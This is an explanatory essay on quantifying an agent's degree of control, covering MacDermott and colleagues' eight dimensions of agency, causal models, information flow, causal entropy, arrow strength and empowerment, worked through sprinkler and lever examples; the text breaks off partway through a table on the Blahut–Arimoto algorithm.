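# Measuring Agency by Degrees: How Much Control an Agent Has, and What Raises or Lowers It

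## What it means to measure control by degrees

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has it. Philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action, done for a reason, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes a much broader sense, in which any two things that affect each other act on each other. Neither sense includes a scale for measuring agency. Researchers in causal inference, information theory, psychology and artificial intelligence have added one by asking how far an agent's choices determine the variables around it, and what raises or lowers that amount.

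People ordinarily speak of control as a matter of degree. *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2026) gives the example of a cyclist who has some control over how long the ride to work takes, and more after training.

People's own impression of how much control they have is a poor guide. Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014), in *Obsessive–compulsive disorder patients have a reduced sense of control*, showed 52 people an unlit bulb on a screen, let them choose whether to press the spacebar, and afterwards asked them to rate their control over the bulb from 0 to 100. The bulb lit on 65% of trials in some blocks and 35% in others, whether or not they pressed. Ratings averaged 36 in the 65% blocks and 20 in the 35% blocks, although the correct rating was always 0. The experimenters knew the correct rating only because they had designed the task. To measure control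 in a system that wasn't designed for the purpose, we first need to define control.

### Eight dimensions of agency

The Causal Incentives Working Group, which applies causal models to AI safety, has argued that agency comes in degrees. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, meaning acting as if trying to direct the world somewhere in particular. They split agency into eight dimensions, using the example of Mr Jones, who can turn his garden sprinkler on or leave it off.

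Degrees of freedom, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, are the options open to the agent. Mr Jones has two options. A thermostat can choose only its heater output, while most people can choose from many movements and words. Influence is the effect of the agent's choice on the world, which in this example is how green the grass is. A language model that talks only with its developers has less influence than one that millions of people use.

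Adaptation is the part that MacDermott and colleagues consider most important. Mr Jones waters the lawn because water makes it green, and if he sowed a grass that needed no water he would probably stop. Four of the eight dimensions describe how an agent adjusts in this way:

- speed (a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species grows warmer fur over evolutionary time)
- effectiveness, or how well the agent performs with the change compared with how it performs without it
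- robustness, the range of changes in the environment that it copes with
- retargetability, the range of different goals that it can take up

Coherence is the extent to which an agent's separate decisions serve the same goal. The last of the eight is self-preservation, included because an agent that does not last cannot pursue anything for long. The post also suggests adding two more: how cleanly a boundary, such as a skin or a cell wall, separates the agent from its surroundings, and how much of its surroundings the agent perceives.

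This list is conceptual and does not produce a score. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they also note that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, exceeds humans in coherence and has far fewer degrees of freedom. They don't say how to weigh one against the other. They leave for later work whether a smaller set of independent dimensions underlies the list, along with a more practical question: "When is agency enhanced and when is it diminished?" One of their cases is a person who plays chess with the help of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player. That person will win more games but decide fewer of the moves, so whether their agency has grown or shrunk depends on whether one counts wins or decisions.

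How much agency an agent has also depends on the frame, MacDermott and colleagues' term for the variables in the model. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

### Influence, control and goal-directedness

The sprinkler also shows the difference between influence and control, which everyday talk does not separate. Suppose its head has come loose and sprays in whatever direction the water pushes it. Opening the tap still wets patches of lawn that would have stayed dry, so Mr Jones has influence, meaning that his choice changes a variable, or at least its probabilities. But he cannot choose which patches get wet. If he tightens the head so that it waters the strip he points it at, he gains control, the ability to bring a variable to a value of his choosing.

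Now suppose he runs the sprinkler at six every evening, in drought and heavy rain alike, and keeps doing so after he has replaced the grass with gravel. He can control how wet the ground gets as well as before, but he lacks goal-directedness, because no outcome on the ground explains or predicts what he does.

Dennett (2019) draws the first of these distinctions, writing that "Causation and control are not the same thing", and illustrates it with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but can't change its path after release, whereas the pilot of a model aircraft can correct its course until it lands. Influence can even make the world harder to predict. *Infants and Mobiles* (2026), a modelling study of how infants come to understand cause and effect, considers an action that turns a mobile's regular motion into random motion.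 The action clearly has an effect, but models that detect influence only when actions make outcomes more predictable will miss it.

In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd measures control by how often an agent succeeds across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent tries to carry out the same intention. A single success is not enough to establish control. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie's intention caused exactly the result he intended, but he would very likely have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or a mile an hour faster. Shepherd also describes a dart player who hits the bullseye in 11 throws out of 100, lands within one inch of it in 46 and within five inches in 82. The player's degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close counts as a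 hit. Shepherd doubts that "total control" refers to anything precise, and the dart player shows why, since a success rate can be calculated only for a specified target and set of circumstances.

Control seems hard to describe without some reference to a target. Winning observes in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* that people often associate control with a goal or set-point, but not plain causal operations such as transport. But the target can be hypothetical. Mr Jones with his gravel could flood the ground or keep it dry if he wanted to, and that is enough for control.

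### Causal models, interventions and policies

All the measures need a way to state what would happen if the agent chose differently. Most of them use a structural causal model, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as four items, ⟨U, V, F, P⟩. U is the set of background causes that the model doesn't explain, and V is the set of variables that it does. F contains a function for each variable in V that determines the variable's value from its causes, and P is a probability distribution over U.

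*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives a causal model of a lawn. Rain is the background cause and has a probability of 30%. The grass becomes green only if it rains or the sprinkler is on. All the randomness comes from the rain, and the rain and the sprinkler together determine whether the grass becomes green.

An intervention, written do(sprinkler = on), sets a variable from outside. It puts a constant in place of the function that normally determines the sprinkler's state and leaves the other functions unchanged. The grass is green with probability 1 if the sprinkler is forced on, and with probability 0.3 if it is forced off, because then the grass is green only if it rains.

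A policy is the agent's own rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A sensible policy for Mr Jones, who can see the weather, is to water when it is not raining. His grass is then green every day. A neighbour who recorded this would see green grass with and without the sprinkler, and could easily conclude that the sprinkler is useless. But the sprinkler is off only on rainy days. If she intervened to keep it off whatever the weather, the grass would be green with probability 0.3. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) state in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that observing X at a value and setting X to that value give the same probability for Y only when the dependence comes from X's direct influence on Y and no common cause confounds the two. Here the rain is a common cause, since it affects both the grass and Mr Jones's decision.

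### Average effects and bits

The simplest number to take from such a model is the average causal effect. For two variables with values 0 and 1, Janzing and colleagues define it as

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

For the sprinkler this is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Psychologists obtain much the same quantity by counting. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* describes the usual laboratory standard, which uses four frequencies: action followed by outcome, action without outcome, outcome without action, and neither. From these they calculate how often the outcome follows the action and how often it occurs without the action, then subtract the second rate from the first. In the light-bulb experiment both rates were 65% in one kind of block and 35% in the other, so the difference was 0 in both kinds.

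An average effect can hide large effects in individual cases. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a drug that has a 90% chance of helping a patient and a 10% chance of harming them because of hidden health conditions. The drug's average effect is positive, even though it harms patients who have those conditions. For variables with many values, the average effect is a difference between two means, so it can also miss changes that leave the mean the same. A tap that makes a shower swing between scalding and freezing without changing its mean temperature has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the shower drastically.

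Measures from information theory respond to changes of that kind. They start from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and one that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average.

If a timer runs the sprinkler on a random 30% of days, regardless of the weather, the grass is green on 51% of days, and the uncertainty about whether it is green is almost exactly 1 bit. Learning that the sprinkler was on removes all of this uncertainty. Learning that it was off leaves 0.88 bits, and since that happens on 70% of days, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.62 bits. The mutual information between the sprinkler and the grass is therefore about 0.38 bits.

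Under Mr Jones's own policy of watering on dry days the mutual information is 0, because the grass is always green and there is no uncertainty to reduce. The average effect is 0.7 under both arrangements, since an intervention overrides whatever policy was in place. Mutual information therefore describes an agent together with its habits. (Empowerment, which belongs to the same family, removes the habits by taking the largest value that any choice of action probabilities could achieve.)

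Solomyak and colleagues describe a treasure-hunt game in which two definitions of controllability give different results. Players buy up to three tickets for one of two vehicles, only one of which goes to the treasure. On one kind of planet, a single ticket guarantees a seat. On another, one ticket never gets the player aboard, two do so half the time and three always do. The first definition is the best achievable chance of reaching the treasure minus the worst. Both planets score 1, since three tickets for the right vehicle always succeed and three for the wrong one always fail. The second definition is mutual information. With all seven options equally likely (no ticket, or one to three tickets for either vehicle), Solomyak and colleagues calculate about 0.9 bits for the first planet and about 0.4 for the second. They note that these figures would change if the options had other probabilities.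 Neither definition is mistaken, since the first measures what a player with enough money could do, and the second measures how closely outcomes track the choices of a player who picks at random.

### Two levers

The lawn example is too complicated for comparing many measures. Two smaller systems, each with one lever and one lamp, show most of the disagreements between the measures.

**The unreliable lever.** With probability q the lamp follows the lever: on for up, off for down. Otherwise a fair coin sets the lamp, and the coin lands the same way whichever position the lever is in. The coin sometimes gives the desired result by luck, so

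P(on | do(up)) = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, and P(on | do(down)) = (1 − q)/2.

The average effect is the difference between the probability that the lamp is on after "up" and the probability that it is on after "down", which equals q. At q = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At q = 1 the lever is an ordinary switch, and at q = 0 it is disconnected. Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, used the same design in a video game. A vehicle moved in the direction of the arrow key with some probability and otherwise in a random direction, which could be the one the player had pressed.

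**The scrambled lever.** Before each trial, a hidden fair coin determines whether "up" turns the lamp on or off, and "down" does the opposite. The lamp is on with probability 1/2 whichever way the lever goes, so the lever's average effect is 0. Janzing and colleagues use this structure to object to the average effect as a measure of causal strength, because once the coin has landed, the lever fully determines whether the lamp is on. Its influence disappears only when one averages over the coin.

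On any single trial, a two-position lever can relate to a two-state lamp in only four ways. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) lists these as the four functions from {0,1} to {0,1}. The levers differ in the proportion of trials on which each relation holds.

| Relation on a given trial | Unreliable lever | Scrambled lever |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp matches the lever | q | 1/2 |
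| Lamp does the opposite | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lamp on either way | (1 − q)/2 | 0 |
| Lamp off either way | (1 − q)/2 | 0 |
| **Average effect** | **q** | **0** |

The average effect is the first row minus the second, so it is 0 both when the two are equally common and when neither ever occurs. The scrambled lever, which makes a difference on every trial, is an example of the first case. The unreliable lever at q = 0 is an example of the second, because it is disconnected and never makes a difference. Someone who moves either lever thousands of times without seeing the coins will collect the same statistics from both, with the lamp on half the time whatever the lever's position. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* proves more generally that whole families of models can agree on every observation and every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened in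 a given case.

A person using the scrambled lever determines the lamp's state every time but doesn't know in advance which state it will be. This could count as complete control, no control, or an amount that depends on whether the person may look at the coin first. Each answer corresponds to a way of measuring control.

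## The causal strength of one variable on another

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, whatever the reason. Two variables that share a cause can have high mutual information even though neither affects the other. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather, which occurs on half of all days, and advertising, which the shop does on a quarter of days, each raise sales by one level. Warm weather also brings out people in shorts, but the shorts have no effect on sales.

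The uncertainty about a shop's ice cream sales on a given day is 1.41 bits. Counting the people in shorts removes 0.56 bits of it, while learning whether the shop advertised removes only 0.41. But handing out shorts would not sell more ice cream, so the amount of uncertainty a variable removes does not measure its causal effect on sales.

One variable can also influence another without being correlated with it. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two variables that copy the result of a fair coin, and a detector that shows 0 if the copies agree and 1 if they differ. The copies share 1 bit of information, although neither affects the other. The detector always shows 0, so it shares no information with the coin. But if someone held one copy fixed, the detector would depend entirely on the coin, through the other copy. Mr Jones's lawn, which is green every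 day because he waters it when it is dry, is a similar case.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani's remedy resembles the way hydrologists follow water through a river, by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looking for it downstream. Their equivalent of the dye is a random choice of X that is independent of everything else in the system. Any information about this choice that turns up in Y must have come from X. They define the information flow from X to Y as

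I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / p*(y) ], with p*(y) = Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)).

Here p(x) is how often X ordinarily takes the value x, and p*(y) is the probability of y averaged over all settings of X. If no setting changes the probabilities of Y, every ratio is 1 and the flow is 0. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the quantity more simply, as the mutual information between X and Y when X is randomised.

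In the ice-cream shop, the flow from shorts to sales is 0. The flow from advertising to sales is 0.41 bits, the same as their mutual information, because they have no common cause. On the lawn, the flow from the sprinkler to the grass's colour is 0.48 bits, although their observed mutual information is 0. Mr Jones runs the sprinkler on 70% of days. If a random draw decided when to run it, equally often but regardless of the weather, the grass would be green on 79% of days. The uncertainty about its colour would then be 0.74 bits, and learning the result of the draw would remove 0.48 bits of it.

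A conditional version of the flow fixes a third variable by intervention, then averages over that variable's values. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats the plain flow as a measure of X's total effect and the conditional flow as a measure of X's effect along paths that don't pass through the third variable. It notes as a limitation that the framework has no counterpart to Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects, which split an effect between paths without setting the third variable to a constant.

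Information flow can distinguish systems that look identical to an observer. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two variables start with opposite values, 0 and 1, and swap values at every step. They produce the same sequence whether each copies the other's last value or inverts its own. The flow from one variable to the other is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if each inverts its own value, since they then don't interact.

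Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, is the information that X's past adds about Y's next value once Y's own past is known. It is 0 in both cases because Y's past already fully predicts Y's next value. Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish the two systems. They therefore add occasional copying errors, which reveal which variable copies the other. With one error in a hundred, their formulas give 0.92 bits for the influence of X on Y's next value, but only 0.06 bits for transfer entropy. Directed information, a related measure of what passes from one sequence to another, has the same problem because it also conditions on the receiving sequence's whole past.

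*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects to the whole approach, arguing that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the flows that were there before. We can infer a river's flow from a small amount of dye because quantities of water add up, but Ay and Polani themselves point out that quantities of information don't. This matters in practice for Mr Jones because 0.48 bits describes a lawn whose sprinkler runs independently of the weather, while his depends on it.

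### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes and colleagues start from a different description of mutual information, as a reduction in uncertainty, and replace learning X's value with setting it. The causal entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets X:

H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = Σ p(x′) H(Y | do(X = x′)).

X′ is the intervention protocol, a list of how often the person will choose each setting. The causal information gain, H(Y) − H_c, is the uncertainty about Y before any intervention minus the causal entropy. In the ice-cream shop, it is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so the owner can use it to choose the right variable.

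Information flow can also be written as an uncertainty about Y minus the causal entropy. It starts from the uncertainty about Y when an unobserved random draw sets X, whereas causal information gain starts from the uncertainty in the undisturbed system, with all the agent's habits in place. In their later paper, *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove that causal entropy can never exceed the uncertainty under such a random draw, so information flow cannot be negative. Causal information gain can be negative, because causal entropy can exceed the uncertainty in the undisturbed system.

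For example, Mr Jones's grass is always green, so the original uncertainty is 0. If a random draw sets his sprinkler, running it on 70% of days, the remaining uncertainty is 0 when it is on and 0.88 bits when it is off. This averages 0.26 bits, so the gain is −0.26 bits. The gain is negative because overriding a sensible policy makes the lawn less predictable, even though the sprinkler's influence is unchanged.

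The gain can also be 0 when there is an effect. Suppose the unreliable lever has q = 0.6 and everyone leaves it up, so the lamp is on 80% of the time. Setting the lever down would reduce this to 20%. The uncertainty about the lamp is 0.72 bits in both cases, so the gain is 0 under every protocol. Simoes and colleagues (2023) prove the general point and note that it contradicts Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, who had equated causation with a non-zero value of this kind of measure.

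The gain can depend heavily on the protocol. On the lawn where a timer runs the sprinkler on a random 30% of days, the original uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit. The gain is 1 bit for a protocol that always turns the sprinkler on, 0.12 bits for one that always turns it off, and 0.56 bits for one that sets it by a fair coin toss.

When a protocol uses only one setting, the gain can grow along a chain of causes, even though influence should weaken or at most stay the same. Simoes and colleagues give an example in which X affects Y and Y affects Z. A fair coin ordinarily chooses between two settings of X. The first makes Y either 1 or 2 with equal probability, the second makes Y equal 3, and Z records only whether Y is 3. If the protocol always chooses the first setting, the gain is 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, because the remaining randomness in Y makes no difference to Z. If the protocol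 instead chooses the setting by a fair coin, both gains are 1 bit.

### Specificity and perfect control

Philosophers of biology faced the problem of choosing a distribution earlier, when they tried to say how specific a cause is to its effect. A dial that sets a lamp to any of eight brightness levels is a more specific cause of its brightness than an on-off switch. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) measure specificity with information theory and show that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. They apply the measure to DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Simoes and colleagues say this measure is the same as their causal information gain when all settings are equally likely.

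With equally likely settings, the eight-level dial scores 3 bits and the switch scores 1. If the dial had sixteen positions, with two neighbouring positions for each brightness level, it would still score 3 bits, although the mapping from positions to levels would no longer be one-to-one. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that "specificity" covers at least two concepts, and that most attempts to formalise it have captured only one. The usual measure captures the range of effects that a cause can produce. His alternative, the variation of information, adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. It is 0 for the eight-position dial and 1 bit for the sixteen-position one, because each brightness level could come from either of two positions.

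The redundant positions don't reduce anyone's control over the lamp, since a person can still choose any brightness. Perfect control, in the sense of being able to bring a variable to any value one chooses, has two conditions:

- every value of the output can be produced by some setting of the input
- once the input is set, no variation in the output remains

A traffic light whose operator can choose red or green, but never amber, meets the second condition but fails the first. The unreliable lever meets the first, since it can produce both states of the lamp, but fails the second because it leaves some variation in the lamp's state at any q below 1.

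The conditions correspond to the two terms whose difference is the information flow. For an output with n values, the first term reaches its maximum, log₂ n, only if every value occurs equally often. The second term is 0 only if setting the input leaves no uncertainty about the output. So without perfect control, no choice of input frequencies can make the flow equal log₂ n. Causal entropy, the uncertainty that remains after an intervention, covers only the second condition, although Simoes and colleagues describe it as a measure of control. For example, always turning the sprinkler on leaves no uncertainty about the grass, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the grass turn brown.

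### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a single arrow in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it affects directly. They first list five properties that they consider natural for such a measure:

- **Removal.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still account for which variables are independent of which.
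- **Simple pair.** If X affects Y and nothing else is involved, the strength equals their mutual information.
- **Locality.** The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- **Lower bound.** The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y that remains when Y's other direct causes are known.
- **Heredity.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

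Several familiar measures break these postulates. One is the average effect, which is 0 for the scrambled lever, where a hidden coin determines whether "up" means on or off. If we used it to measure causal strength, the removal postulate would let us delete the arrow from lever to lamp. The remaining graph would imply that someone who knew how the coin landed could learn nothing more about the lamp from the lever's position, when they could use it to tell whether the lamp was on.

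| Measure | Case in which it fails | Postulate broken |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect; share of variance explained | Scrambled lever: both are 0 | Removal |
| Transfer entropy; directed information | Y copies X, which copied Y one step earlier: both are 0 instead of 1 bit | Simple pair and locality together |
| Information flow, nothing held fixed | Scrambled lever: 0, though the lever determines the lamp once the coin is known | Removal; lower bound |
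| Information flow, other cause held fixed | Same frequencies, but a different value depending on which of the two causes affects the other | Locality |

Ordinary mutual information is an unsuitable measure of causal strength because a common cause Z can make it positive even when there is no causal arrow between X and Y. Conditioning on Z can hide a real effect. If X is a perfect copy of Z, Z already determines X, so the conditional mutual information between X and Y is 0 however strongly X affects Y.

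Janzing and colleagues' own measure treats each arrow as a wire between two electronic devices. They cut the wire from X to Y and connect the loose end to an independent copy of X, a random source that produces each value as often as X does but has no connection to the rest of the system. Then they compare the system's probabilities before and after the cut. The comparison uses relative entropy, the average of log₂(old probability / new probability) over what happens in the uncut system, which is 0 only if the cut changes nothing. If Y has one other cause, Z, the strength of the arrow is

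C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(x′) P(y | x′, z) ],

where the sum in the denominator runs over the values x′ of the independent copy.

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or whether they want the vaccine. The arrow's strength measures how much this redistribution would change the probability of infection among people of the same age who share the same wish to be vaccinated or not.

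The same calculation works for Mr Jones. After the cut, the grass receives water from a sprinkler that runs on a random 70% of days. Nothing changes on rainy days. On dry days, which are 70% of the total, the grass is now green with probability 0.7 instead of 1. The strength is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.36 bits. Information flow with the weather held fixed would be 0, because fixing the weather also fixes what Mr Jones does. Janzing and colleagues object to this feature of the conditional flow, because the sprinkler is part of why the grass is always green.

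They prove that the strength of an arrow equals the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) plus a second term that is never negative. The second term adds the influence that I(X;Y|Z) misses when the causes X and Z are dependent. It is zero if X and Z are independent, and in the Mr Jones example it accounts for all 0.36 bits.

The joint strength of several arrows can exceed the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose a sender transmits five copies of a fair bit and a receiver goes with the majority. Cutting any one or two of the arrows into the receiver changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but cutting all five removes 1 bit. Joint strength can also exceed the information in the source. If ten variables each copy the same fair bit, the ten arrows have a joint strength of 10 bits, even though the source has only two states. The 10 bits measure how much of the system depends on the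 source's state.

Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* proposes another measure that satisfies the postulates and doesn't require intervening on the system. Unlike Ay and Polani's flow, it also obeys a chain rule, so the information from several causes can be split into parts that add up to the total.

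### The two levers in bits

If a fair coin sets each lever, "up" and "down" are equally common and neither depends on anything hidden. The lamp is then on half the time for both levers, and its state has 1 bit of uncertainty.

For the unreliable lever at q = 0.5, the lamp is on with probability 0.75 after "up" and 0.25 after "down". Either setting reduces the uncertainty about the lamp from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the information flow from lever to lamp is 0.19 bits. For the scrambled lever, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 after either setting, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the flow is 0.

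To calculate arrow strength, we include the hidden variables in the graph. The unreliable lever has two hidden variables. One determines whether the lamp follows the lever on a given trial, and the other is the coin that sets the lamp when it doesn't. We then cut the wire and feed the lamp's end with an independent fair coin. On the half of trials when the lamp was following the lever, the lever's position made the lamp's state certain before the cut. That state now has probability 1/2, which contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. On the other half, nothing changes, so the average is 0.5 bits. The scrambled lever determines the lamp on every trial once its coin has landed, so cutting its wire contributes 1 bit every time, and its strength is 1 bit.

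| Lever | Average effect | Information flow (bits) | Arrow strength, hidden variables modelled (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, q = 1 (ordinary switch) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Unreliable, q = 0 (disconnected) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disagreement comes from what each calculation treats as known. Leave the hidden variables out of the graph and only a simple pair remains, for which arrow strength must equal mutual information. It falls to 0.19 and 0 bits. Conversely, if one holds the hidden variables fixed, the information flow rises to 0.5 and 1 bit. (Coarser descriptions of a system can change its measured values in other ways too.)

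So someone who doesn't know whether the lamp was following the lever on a given trial learns 0.19 bits about the lamp from the lever's position. Someone who does know learns 1 bit on the trials when it was and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. With the scrambled lever, the corresponding knowledge lets someone who would otherwise learn nothing about the lamp learn its state exactly.

An engineer deciding which wires a circuit needs should use the arrow strengths. The scrambled lever's wire is essential, because without it the lamp would no longer respond to the combination of lever and coin. For a person who wants the lamp on and can't see the coin, information flow is the better guide. The scrambled lever has as much influence over the lamp as an ordinary switch, but it gives this person no control, because they succeed 50% of the time whether or not they use it. With the unreliable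 lever, they succeed 75% of the time.

Both measures also depend on how often the agent uses each setting. If someone puts the lever up on 90% of trials, the flow through the unreliable lever drops from 0.19 to 0.07 bits, and the scrambled lever's arrow strength drops from 1 bit to 0.47. If they never move the lever, all these values are 0, even though the wiring is the same. Janzing and colleagues accept this dependence because they want to measure factual influence and because the effects of rarely used settings are hard to estimate from data. They mention channel capacity as an alternative. It is the largest mutual information over all input frequencies, so it measures the influence a variable could have.

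## Empowerment: the most information an agent's actions can carry

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output. It defines the agent's empowerment as the capacity of this channel, in bits.

Empowerment is meant to be a quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase when it has no particular task. Bacteria benefit from more sugar around them, chimpanzees from higher status and people from more money, and each of these gives them more options. A similar idea in the board game Othello is mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Its discovery was a breakthrough in strategy, because players with more available moves do better on average.

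Counting an agent's actions doesn't measure its control, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it. This agent has no control, whereas one that can reliably produce either of two distinguishable states has two options.

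Whether two results count as different depends on where they are measured. Turning a page with your left hand instead of your right leaves the same page on top, but it feels different. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know this if you never perceive any effect. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that reach the agent's own sensors. If Mr Jones ran his sprinkler by remote control from abroad, with no camera on the lawn, his empowerment over the grass would be 0, although the grass would still respond. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, instead use the state of the world as the output, so their version would give him the same value abroad as at home.

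### The definition

The n-step empowerment of an agent when the world is in state r is

E(r) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S | r),

where A₁ to Aₙ are its next n actions and S is its sensor reading after the last of them. The maximum is over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. The agent picks a whole sequence in advance and carries it out without looking, which makes this the open-loop version. (Agents that can react along the way need a closed-loop version.) An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length n, and the calculation treats each sequence as a single large action.

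The outcome probabilities must describe what happens when someone sets the actions from outside. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their review *Empowerment*, therefore define the capacity as the largest information flow, in Ay and Polani's sense, that any random choice of actions could produce. They add that records of an agent's ordinary behaviour are enough only if its actions and readings have no common cause and the readings don't affect the actions. Mr Jones's records are not enough, because the rain is a common cause.

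Unlike mutual information, capacity can differ between the two directions. A working switch has a capacity of 1 bit from lever to lamp but 0 bits from lamp to lever, because unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the lever.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. If the agent can reach and tell apart k outcomes, that entropy is largest when all of them are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by choosing suitable probabilities for its actions. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ k. An ordinary switch gives 1 bit of empowerment and each brightness dial gives 3 bits, the same as their causal specificity.

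Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay still. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two steps and 2n² + 2n + 1 in n steps. After five steps it has 61 possible positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. It has 3,125 possible action sequences, which would give 11.6 bits if each led to a different cell.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* measures only the reading at the end of the sequence, which can hide differences in control. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives examples in which two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control over the path. Suppose an agent enters either the left or the right of two parallel corridors and then walks along it. It has two possible positions after every step, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. If doors let it change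 corridors at each step, its number of possible positions and its empowerment stay the same, but after two steps it has four possible paths instead of two. The 2019 paper also objects that the choice of n is arbitrary.

One remedy, which Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for in 2005, is to treat the whole series of readings as the output. The agent with doors then scores 2 bits over two steps, while the agent without them still scores 1. But Salge and colleagues warn against recording too much. If the sensor also stored every action the agent had taken, every sequence would have a distinct reading. Empowerment would then equal the logarithm of the number of sequences, whether the agent was shut in a cell or in an open field.

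### Why the probabilities need maximising

Assuming that an agent chooses all its actions equally often is simpler, but it can understate the agent's control. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits), close to the 0 it would be if all the actions did the same thing. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

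The same problem appears when an agent looks further ahead. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states, one of which is a trap the agent can't leave. In one of the other states, the agent's two actions have different outcomes. They convert information in nats into an effective number of outcomes, so 0.69 nats becomes 2. With equal probabilities, this number falls from 2 for single actions to 1.14 for sequences of five, because most of the 32 sequences end in the trap. At capacity, it stays at 2, because maximising the information gives little or no weight to sequences that merely repeat an outcome.

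Researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all.
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]. This is how far the action's outcomes depart from the overall pattern, in bits.
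4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2. The average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, estimates the empowerment, and one stops when it hardly changes.

With 100 actions, the common outcome starts with a probability of 0.99 and the rare one with 0.01. Step 4 multiplies the probability of each of the 99 equivalent actions by 1/0.99 and the probability of the odd action by 100. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of 1/2 and the others share the remaining half. The estimate is now 1 bit, which is exact. One pass is always enough in a deterministic world.

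Noise makes the algorithm take longer. Suppose a lever is sticky, so that "up" always turns the lamp on but "down" turns it off only half the time.

| Passes completed | Probability of "down" | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
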